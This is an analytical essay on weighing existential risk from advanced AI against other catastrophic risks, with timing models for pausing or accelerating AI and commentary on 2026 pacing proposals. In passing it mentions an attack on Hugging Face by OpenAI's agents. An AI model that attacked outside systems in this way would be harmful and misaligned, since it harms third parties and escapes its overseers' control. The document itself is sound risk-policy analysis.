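A better safeguard would be to have people with no stake in the decision about AI estimate the baseline, and to publish their estimate before anyone compares it with the danger from AI. An enthusiast couldn't then add his three points without publicly disagreeing with the estimators. The same safeguard doesn't work for residual risk, because that estimate depends on how capable and trustworthy AI will be. Residual risk is probably the easiest of the three numbers to fudge.

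### Learning before deciding

As Axios observes, a 10% P(doom) inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It may differ greatly in meaning from a 10% failure rate observed in a thousand rockets. Averages don't show this difference, which can matter a great deal when deciding what to do next.

Suppose AI-caused risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is still 10%, and the other numbers are unchanged. The average net figure is +2.9 points, so a government that looks only at the average never builds AI and accepts the 8% baseline. Now suppose the government can find out which value is correct before it decides, without giving anything up.

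| AI-caused risk | Total risk with AI | Safer choice | Risk after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.98% | Build | 2.98% |
| 18% | 18.82% | Don't build | 8.00% |
| Average of the two | 10.90% | | 5.49% |

The expected risk falls from 8% to about 5.5%, although nobody has made AI safer or improved defences against pandemics. It falls because the government builds only when building is the safer choice.

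An imperfect test would help less. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever value is correct. After a reassuring result, the expected total risk with AI is 0.8 × 2.98% + 0.2 × 18.82%, or about 6.1%, so the government builds. After a worrying result, it doesn't build, and the risk is 8%. The two results are equally likely, so the expected risk is about 7.1%. If the test were right less than about 68% of the time, it wouldn't help, because the government should refuse to build even after a reassuring result.

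Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the distribution of risk around a central estimate is at least as important as the estimate itself. Most models of AI catastrophe require several steps to go wrong, and multiplying their uncertain probabilities tends to give a low risk in many possible worlds and a very high risk in a few. If there is a 90% chance that AI-caused risk is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 82%, the average is still 10%. But a government that could learn the true value would build AI nine times out of ten, and its expected risk would be about 3.5%.

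These objections apply to reporting only the average net figure, not to netting done properly. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends representing uncertainty with explicit probability distributions. A decision analysis that did so would include "study first" among the options and calculate its value, and it could use the net figure to do this. In the table above, the net figure is either −5.0 points or +10.8. In half of cases the government learns that it should build after all and gains 5.0 points, so learning is worth 2.5 points on average, the same as before.

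But even the full distribution of the net figure doesn't show which risk to study. Suppose everyone knows that AI-caused risk is 10%, but baseline risk is either 2% or 14%. The average baseline is again 8% and the average net figure is again +2.9 points. Learning the baseline first would cut the expected risk to about 6.5%, because the government would build only if the baseline turned out to be 14%. In this case the government should pay for research on viruses and nuclear arsenals, whereas in the first example it should pay for tests of AI systems. To choose between them, it needs to know which of the two risks is uncertain, and by how much.

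In practice, learning takes time, and the dangers that AI might have prevented continue in the meantime. The figures above are therefore the most that perfect information could be worth to this government.

### Imposing a risk and failing to remove one

Someone could accept all the arithmetic and still think the risk from AI deserves extra weight because of who creates it. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a company builds an AI that destroys humanity, it has killed people, whereas a government that declines to build AI and then can't stop a pandemic has at worst let people die.

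On this view, AI-caused risk matters in itself, no matter how often another catastrophe would have happened instead, because killing people who would have died later anyway is still killing them. Suppose again that AI-caused risk is 5% and total risk with AI is 5.95%. A government that counts a catastrophe caused by AI as twice as bad as any other gets 2 × 5% + 0.95%, or 10.95%, and refuses to build. With a weight of up to about 1.4 instead of 2, it would build. To work this out, the government has to know that 5 of the 5.95 percentage points come from AI.

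Consent is also a reason to keep the estimates separate. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The plane and the reactor are poor comparisons because they have safer alternatives: a passenger can stay at home and a country can burn gas. Patients do accept treatments that dangerous when their disease is worse, but they are asked first. One reader of Bostrom's paper complained, much as Häggström did, that the paper's comparison with risky surgery leaves the timing of the operation to a "utilitarian social planner".

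A consequentialist, who judges choices only by their results, will answer that the deaths are equally bad whatever causes them. Nobody has consented to the risk from engineered viruses or nuclear weapons either, and a government that bans AI leaves people exposed to both. If no one may impose a risk on humanity without everyone's consent, neither building AI nor banning it is permissible. If building AI lowers everybody's risk from 8% to 5.95%, everybody has the same reason to agree to it.

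Judging by results does not commit anyone to reckless gambles either. In a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Charles Jones asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for the wealth AI might bring. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In his models, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility). If wellbeing levels off more quickly and cannot rise above some limit, only much smaller risks are worth taking.

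The extinction risk worth accepting for higher consumption depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and current consumption is 1. With logarithmic utility, a year in which they consume c is worth 6 + ln c. A gamble that either kills everyone with probability x or multiplies consumption by 20 is then worth taking if (1 − x)(6 + ln 20) is greater than 6, which is true for any x below about 33%. If a year is instead worth 7 − 1/c, it is still worth 6 today but can never be worth more than 7. Even unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. This lower limit comes from the change in the utility function, without any extra weight on imposed risks.

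The consequentialist's answer is convincing when a government that everyone trusts makes the decisions, using estimates that everyone accepts. It is much weaker now, because people disagree about the estimates and companies make many of the decisions. For example, someone who believes that AI-caused risk is 18% has no reason to agree to a choice that is safe only if that risk is 5%.

The company's interests may also differ from everybody else's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more. It concludes that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk. In the illustration, humanity should accept an AI-caused risk of up to 7.1%. If a company would accept up to 20%, it doesn't build while the risk is 25%, and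 humanity faces the 8% baseline. If a new safety technique then lowers the AI-caused risk to 15%, the company builds, and the total risk rises to about 16%.

Even a consequentialist can accept one reason to publish AI-caused risk separately. Most of the people exposed to that risk don't decide whether to take it, and without a separate figure they can't tell whether they would have taken an AI company's gamble themselves.

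### Drugs and dangerous viruses

Other fields have long weighed dangers against protections, and some keep the two separate until someone makes a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a formal method for new medicines in a 2013 plan and explained it further in its 2023 guidance, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*. The agency's reviewers fill in a table with separate rows for the disease, existing treatments, the new drug's benefits, and its risks together with ways of managing them. For each row, they record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions. Agency officials then weigh everything in a written summary. They may use quantitative models, but the framework has no formula that turns the rows into a single score.

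The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab shows how a separate account of risk can help doctors choose patients. The FDA approved it in 2004, but the manufacturers withdrew it a few months later because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. In 2006, before it had adopted the table, the FDA let the drug return under strict controls. Researchers then studied who got the infection. By 2012, the agency could report a risk of about 11 in 1,000 for patients with three known risk factors, including a positive blood test for antibodies to the virus responsible. Patients without the antibodies had a risk far below 1 in 1,000. Doctors could then choose patients much better than any average would have allowed. This is a real case of the value-of-learning example, though humanity can't try AI on a few thousand people first.

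A table of benefits and risks doesn't settle how much benefit justifies how much risk, or prevent mistakes about the benefit. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it removed a protein from patients' brains, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help them. None of the agency's eleven outside advisers had accepted the key trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The drug's side effects, which included brain swelling, showed up on scans, but its benefit was much harder to check, and most of the dispute was about the benefit.

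Research on dangerous viruses is more like AI, because an accident could harm people all over the world who never agreed to the experiment. Gain-of-function research can make a virus more transmissible or deadlier, and its supporters hope to learn how to prepare for natural pandemics. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to write the *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, which appeared in 2016.

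Gryphon estimated the risk of laboratory accidents with numerical models, mostly by comparing altered viruses with unaltered ones. It assessed theft and deliberate misuse partly in numbers, and the benefits in words. The risks and benefits weren't in the same units, so nobody could have subtracted one from the other. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had to combine them, and in May 2016 it concluded that only a small part of the research was worrying enough to need extra oversight, and that the government shouldn't fund some studies because their possible benefits didn't justify the risks. At the end of 2017, the government introduced a special review for the most worrying proposals and lifted the pause.

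Examining the risks and benefits separately and in detail gave the board better options than allowing or banning everything. For example, it could ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. A net figure for the whole field would never have led it to that question. But the arrangement didn't last. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that the rules were too vague about which proposals needed the special review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. The analysts had separated the risks and benefits carefully enough, but the government never stated how much benefit would justify a given risk, so each new set of officials could weigh them differently.

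## Deciding whether to pause, and for how long

In the illustration, total risk is 10.9% if humanity builds advanced AI now and 8% if it doesn't build it this century, so a government choosing between the two should not build it. But many people who want to slow AI down propose waiting, making AI safer and then building it. Today's net figure of +2.9 points isn't enough to judge that proposal, because it is the same whether or not AI-caused risk will fall during the wait. If AI-caused risk will fall from 10% to 5% over the next five years, the government should wait, because the other dangers add only about 0.4 points in that time. If AI-caused risk will still be 10% in five years, waiting and then building only adds danger.

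To decide about a pause, the government needs two yearly rates. One is how quickly AI-caused risk falls while people work on safety. The other is the background hazard (δ), the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from sources other than AI while advanced AI doesn't exist. If δ is constant over the century, the 8% baseline puts it at about 0.083%.

### When another year of waiting pays

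Binder set out this trade-off in 2021, in what Bostrom describes as a minimalist timing model. Humanity waits T years and then builds a superintelligence, which either destroys it or ends every other danger. To come through, humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch. With a constant background hazard, it survives the wait with probability e^(−δT). If p(T) is the AI-caused risk of a launch after T years, it survives both with probability:

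e^(−δT) × (1 − p(T))

Each extra year shrinks the first factor by a fraction δ but raises the second as long as AI is getting safer. Waiting therefore helps while the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, grows proportionally faster than δ. For example, if one more year would cut AI-caused risk from 10% to 9%, the chance of success would rise from 90% to 91%. This proportional gain of 1.1% is about thirteen times the 0.083% lost by waiting.

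Now suppose AI-caused risk falls continuously at 10% a year. When the risk is p, it is falling by 0.1p a year, so the chance of success is growing at a proportional rate of 0.1p/(1 − p). Setting this equal to δ gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

p = δ/(0.1 + δ)

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, people should launch once AI-caused risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 10%, that takes about 23 years. If the background hazard is 1% a year, they should launch at about 9%, after roughly one year. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects how long people wait but not the risk at which they should launch.

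The formula also shows why selfish actors would launch too early. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction might accept a 9% risk from launching, even if humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%.

In the model, superintelligence ends all other dangers, but in the illustration a 1% risk per century remains. Humanity faces that smaller risk whether it waits or not, so only the difference between the two yearly hazards counts against waiting. The table shows the total risk over the century for different waits.

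| Wait before building | AI-caused risk at launch | Total risk over the century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 5 years | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 26 years | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 50 years | 0.07% | 4.6% |
| Not built this century | – | 8.0% |

The best pause is about 26 years, but ten years achieves most of the reduction in risk. Ending the pause several years early or late makes little difference, so rough estimates of the two rates are enough. The net figure compares building now with never building, which are the two worst options in the table.

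These results depend on AI-caused risk continuing to fall. Suppose research can't remove half of the 10% risk, while the other half still falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 20 years, and the total risk is 8.0%, practically the same as never building AI this century. A government that wrongly expects safety research to remove all the danger could wait two decades and be almost no safer than under a ban.

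If AI-caused risk doesn't fall at all, launching immediately is the best choice in the model, however high that risk is. A constant hazard from other causes will eventually destroy humanity, so over unlimited time even a 10% chance of surviving the launch is better than none. This result depends on the hazard never declining. If better vaccines and treaties halved it every fifty years, the total danger from all future centuries would be only about 5.8%, and a launch with a 10% risk would never be worthwhile.

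Using the yearly test can also end a pause too early, because the test covers only a short period. Suppose researchers make no progress for five years and then find a method that cuts AI-caused risk from 10% to 3%. A government following the test would end the pause in the first year, even though waiting the full five years would add less than half a percentage point of risk and remove seven.

### McAleese's two comparisons

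In 2022, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these estimates, alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

McAleese compared this with Ord's estimates for the dangers that build up year by year, including asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. Together they add only about 0.003% a year, so a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. He thought that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

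He thought other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, were a stronger reason to hurry. He put the combined risk from these technologies at about 8% over the century, using Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen and other man-made dangers. Since this was close to Ord's 10% for AI, he concluded that accelerating superintelligence might reduce total risk if the other technologies proved more dangerous than AI, or if their danger was growing.

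That conclusion doesn't follow from his earlier rule, which was to delay if a year of alignment research removes more risk than a year without superintelligence adds. Spread evenly, 8% over a century is a little over 0.08% a year, about a twelfth of the one percentage point a year that he expected research to remove. Even if the other technologies carried a 20% risk, twice Ord's figure for AI, they would add only about 0.2% a year, and delay would still be better under the rule. Hurrying would be better only if they added more than 1% a year, or about 63% over a century.

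McAleese comes closer to his rule when he discusses slowing all risky technologies together. There he says another year of delay for AI might still help even if nobody could slow the others. But he expects research to bring diminishing returns, so at some point another year of research would remove less risk than the possible arrival of another dangerous technology would add.

Technologies don't arrive evenly over a century, and one could defend the comparison of totals on that ground. If the entire 8% fell within the next five years, the risk would be about 1.7% a year, and a superintelligence that was ready before then might be worth launching. But in that case the government needs to know when the dangerous years will come, and it can't work that out from the century total.

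The size of the research effect also matters more than McAleese allows. He says his estimates need only be correct to within a factor of ten, because existential risks differ by much more than that. This is true when he compares one point a year with 0.003%, but not with 0.08%. If research removes only a tenth of a point a year, the benefit of waiting is barely larger than the harm.

He also assumes that the risk falls in a straight line. If it instead fell by 2% of its current level each year, it would still drop by one point in the first year, but after fifty years it would be about 18% instead of zero. Under Binder's rule, with the illustration's background hazard, people would then wait more than a century. Two researchers who agree about next year's progress can therefore recommend pauses that differ by many decades.

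### Waiting when people are dying anyway

Bostrom asks how long people now alive should want to wait before launching AI. In his build-or-never model, they would accept a very high risk of death for the chance of much longer lives. In his timing models, they can delay the launch while AI becomes safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes as they wait.

The yearly chance of death is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. If safety work reduces AI-caused risk at a continuous yearly rate r, his formula for the best delay implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to:

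p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is almost Binder's condition, with ordinary deaths in place of the background hazard. If the risk falls by 10% each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is 18.6%. A starting risk of 10% is already below this, so someone acting for people now alive should launch immediately, while someone who wants to minimise existential risk would wait about 26 years in the illustration. They can agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer, and still give opposite advice, because the first counts the 2.5% of people who die during a year's wait and the second counts the 0.083% chance of catastrophe in that year, which is about a thirtieth as large.

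If the starting risk is 50%, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in AI-caused risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom points out that both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. When progress is slow, too many people die during the wait for each small improvement, and when it is fast, the work is soon done. The best wait is longest when progress is between these extremes. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

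Other assumptions change the length of the waits but not the pattern. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 11.3 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is much better, people should launch sooner, though this effect has a limit. People who are averse to gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer.

Concern for later generations can matter more. One reader of the paper modified the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and found that this changed the results greatly. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice in the model changes from launching immediately to waiting about 6.6 years, by which time the risk has halved.

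In a more detailed model, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, he expects some weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the remaining problems get harder. In this model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

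The idea that a late pause is worth more than an early one applies equally to anyone who wants to reduce existential risk, not only to those who count just the people now alive. But the advice to hurry through the earlier stage depends largely on counting only people now alive, because someone with a low background hazard loses little by taking that stage slowly too.

A late pause also lets people test the system and learn how dangerous it is. In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker starts by treating seven values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so the average is 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%, even if the system hasn't become any safer. Such tests can expose a system that is almost certain to be disastrous, but they can't reliably distinguish a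 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to keep working until the results are good enough to launch, so nobody can fix the length of the pause in advance.

But the world may become more dangerous during a late pause. Bostrom expects that systems just short of full capability could spread the means to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. Medicine might improve too, but new treatments take years to get through trials and reach most patients. He therefore thinks that if death rates change suddenly around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

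### Pauses that go wrong

The argument over pausing became prominent in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In an EA Forum debate that September, Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that researchers learn to align AI by working with capable systems and seeing what goes wrong, and that a pause would deprive them of better systems to learn from. She added that chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies could advance very suddenly once it ended.

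If Belrose is right, AI-caused risk falls more slowly during a pause, and may rise. In the illustration, a ten-year pause that leaves AI-caused risk at 10% raises the total from 10.9% to about 11.6% because of the lost time. If the pause ends in a rush that leaves AI-caused risk at 15%, the total is about 16.5%, roughly five points higher than without the rush.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models, he says, offer almost endless material. Someone who accepts Belrose's argument that researchers need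 capable systems to study could therefore oppose the 2023 pause and support one now. But Amodei runs a company that would have had to stop in 2023, so he has an interest in concluding that a pause then would have achieved little.

Matthew Barnett worried in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause might never end. Some moratoriums on new technologies have been short, but others, such as those on human cloning, have turned into lasting bans. Bostrom suggests that a pause could become permanent even if nobody intends it. A government could keep putting off a launch date, just as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may put it off a moment at a time. The people in charge may also always be fairly young and healthy, and each new group would then have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

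Barnett's objection that a pause might never end is much stronger for someone who thinks humanity can't flourish without advanced AI. In the illustration, the total risk is 10.9% if AI is built now, 5.3% with a ten-year pause, and 8% with a pause that lasts all century. On those numbers, the chance that a pause never ends isn't a reason to skip it. But if a permanent ban is itself an existential catastrophe, a 6% chance of permanence cancels the entire benefit of the ten-year pause.

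Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would make AI itself more dangerous. Developers might move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security might push the work into the military. Others would increase the background hazard. People could go on misusing existing AI without better systems to defend against the misuse, or a dispute over cheating on the pause could lead to conflict between countries. A pause that comes too early could also make people unwilling to accept a later one when it would do more good.

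He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and he admits that even a failed campaign can do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research. The list is most useful for choosing between kinds of pause. A company that leads its rivals can use its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause can last only until a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. A national moratorium can last longer, but with more risk that work moves into the military or abroad. A strict international ban would prevent much of that evasion, but if it became permanent, there would be nowhere left to continue the work. It might also need an enforcement system that could become oppressive.

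### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the most widely signed proposal from inside the AI industry, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but it didn't ask for a pause. Its 1,386 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, say that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

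Preparing an option to pause is easier to justify than pausing, because preparation doesn't require anyone to wait. If the government later decides that the background hazard is too high for a long delay, it will have lost little beyond what it spent preparing. But the preparations may have created some of the dangers on Bostrom's list, such as a control apparatus that somebody could misuse. In a comment published with the statement, one supporter writes that such measures work only if countries adopt them internationally, and could make things worse if carried out badly.

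Amodei went further in September, arguing that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to advance alignment. He was responding to signs that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

If his proposal delays the launch of advanced AI by two years, then in the illustration it lowers total risk as long as it cuts AI-caused risk from 10% to below about 9.87%. If the other dangers had a 50% chance of destroying humanity within a century, AI-caused risk would have to fall below about 8.8%. "Greatly reduce" presumably means a larger cut than either of these, so on these numbers the proposal would lower total risk even by the estimates of someone very worried about pandemics and war.

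People who think AI is already fairly safe could still reasonably reject a two-year delay. If AI-caused risk were only 0.3%, two years of work would have to halve it to make up for the background hazard. People who count only the lifespans of those now alive could also reject it. In Bostrom's model, a two-year delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers AI-caused risk from 10% to about 5.5%. That is a much harder test, but meeting it is possible if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models.

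The test also assumes that the rest of the world waits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies halted for two years while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would disappear well before the halt ended. But Chinese companies learn from each new American model, so they would have less to learn from if those models came more slowly. Under limits on computing power or automated research, ChinaTalk expects the US to lose part of its lead, but probably not all. If American companies kept developing models but delayed releasing them, the lead would probably survive and might grow.

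*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Amodei argues that AI has no fixed probability of causing disaster, because the danger depends on how people build and govern it. He also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The 8% baseline leaves out the harm of delaying these tools. If weaker AI is already in use, a slowdown prolongs the period in which people can misuse it without stronger AI to help stop them. The government should add that danger to the background hazard when it considers a pause.

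The new essay describes what Anthropic would do on its own. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company has delayed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend this period, and that companies could still use the new model for safety work during it.

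Other dangers give little reason to object to delays this short. In the illustration, six more weeks of exposure to them adds less than 0.01 percentage points to total risk. If AI-caused risk falls by 10% a year, the same wait reduces it by about 0.1 percentage points. It is uncertain, though, whether the delay postpones the dangerous stage at all. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic is continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time.

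Critics think the measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14 days.

In his reply, he assumes that six more generations of models will follow once AI starts to improve itself, an assumption he calls optimistic. Six voluntary waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between a year and a year and a half, about as long as Amodei asked for in September. So the legal waiting period might provide that much time, while the voluntary one would fall far short. Even the legal version would gain less time than these sums suggest, because people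 and older models could continue the research during each wait.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't believe that competent management and moderate caution will make superintelligence acceptably safe. If he is right, AI-caused risk stops falling well above zero, as in the example where half the danger never goes away. A longer pause of the same kind would do little good, and people would need either a different approach to alignment or a much longer halt to find one.

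One way to deal with this disagreement is to let evidence determine how long the slowdown lasts. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints that Amodei favours, where a model that reaches a certain level of capability can't advance until its developers have evidence that it is safe in specified ways. This resembles Bostrom's plan of launching or waiting according to test results. Companies would pass the checkpoints soon if Amodei is right about how fast safety improves, but would be stuck for a long time if Mowshowitz is right. The checkpoints have to detect the danger reliably, though, and somebody has to set them. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no thresholds.

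OpenAI answered within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Such a limit might keep AI-caused risk down while in force, but it could also keep AI too weak to remove most of the other dangers. Before agreeing to one, a government would therefore have to estimate both how dangerous the limited system would be and how much protection it could still provide.

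## Deciding whether to accelerate

Suppose safety research has already brought AI-caused risk down to 5%. Total risk with AI is then 5.95%, about two points below the 8% baseline, so a government choosing between building advanced AI and never building it should build it. But this net figure compares a world with AI to a world without it, so it doesn't show that the government should hurry. A later launch would also protect people from other dangers, so accelerating adds only the protection during the years between the two launch dates.

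In the illustration, launching five years earlier reduces the risk from other sources by about 0.37 percentage points. If the later launch would have carried a 5% risk, the earlier one is safer overall only if its own risk is below about 5.35%. Humanity would get almost all of the two-point reduction even if it waited, so the full two points are not a reason to hurry.

### Moving faster through dangerous stages

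In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a formal argument for speed. They study technology as a whole and assume that the yearly chance of a man-made existential catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. Plotted over time, this chance forms a hazard curve. The area under the curve is the cumulative risk X, and humanity's chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

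Suppose people have learned to engineer viruses but can't yet stop them, and each year in this condition carries a 0.2% risk. If the stage lasts 50 years, it adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, which is a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is 4.9%. In general:

X = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

Here h(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes that level. Raising the speed lowers the risk accumulated at every level it applies to. Acceleration can therefore lower the total risk even if it makes the next decade more dangerous by bringing riskier technology sooner.

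This only works if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the area under the curve to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. Permanently stopping technology wouldn't prevent catastrophe either, because the hazard would then never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough replays one would presumably go wrong.

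In the formal model, the hazard eventually falls because richer societies spend more on safety. Works in Progress' *Securing Posterity* argues that people today will sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than people a hundred years ago, because they are richer and value life more. The model has a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner spends heavily and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and they have described pollution in the same way.

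Acceleration then helps in two ways. It shortens the dangerous period, and it gives people who expect a richer future a reason to be more careful now. But this result holds only if the value of extra consumption declines faster than it does under logarithmic utility. Under logarithmic utility, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow to prevent catastrophe from being certain eventually.

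A one-time acceleration brings only a modest gain, even when all the assumptions hold. In the paper's simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. Suddenly skipping ten years of technological development raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If this required launching AI early, and launching early raised AI-caused risk from 10% to more than about 11%, humanity would be worse off.

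### When speed is itself dangerous

Some technologies are dangerous at the moment people introduce them. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If each such experiment carries the same risk regardless of how quickly the experiments follow one another, acceleration makes the danger come sooner without changing its size, but it adds danger if haste makes each experiment riskier.

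The December 2025 version of the paper combines the two kinds of risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose, for example, that technology has to advance by a fixed amount before the world is safe. Each year this takes carries a state risk of 0.1%. The yearly transition risk rises with the square of the speed of progress, and adds up to 4% if the advance takes ten years.

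| Length of the journey | State risk | Transition risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 40 years | 4.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If the journey takes half as long, the yearly transition risk quadruples, so the total transition risk doubles. The safest journey takes twenty years, so someone on course to take forty should speed up and someone on course to take five should slow down.

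In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation. But a government deciding whether to accelerate now also has to know whether growth is currently below or above the safest rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't claim to settle that in the abstract.

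2PM, a business newsletter, drew a bolder conclusion from the paper in January 2026. It argued against slowing technology down because risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," and said that caution should mean steering technology rather than slowing it. But it also quoted the paper's passage on transition risk, which allows that going faster may be more dangerous beyond a certain speed. In the illustration, slowing down would cut the risk to a civilisation on the five-year course by more than half.

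Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves caution that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing about strict regulation sooner.

### From technology in general to AI alone

Their result for state risk applies to an acceleration that speeds up everything affecting the hazard by the same proportion. Speeding up AI alone is different, because AI safety work may not keep up. In a simple case from the paper, the hazard is the technology level divided by (1 + t)², because safety policies and tools improve on a timetable that technology doesn't affect. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2, and humanity survives with probability e^(−2), or about 14%. If it grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

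*AI acceleration*, a *Faster, Please!* newsletter article about the 2024 version, applies the general argument to AI. Its reasoning is that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces the time we are exposed to AI's risks. This is true if every step is as safe when hurried. But some steps may consist of finding out what went wrong with the previous system, and faster chips or more money may not shorten that work much.

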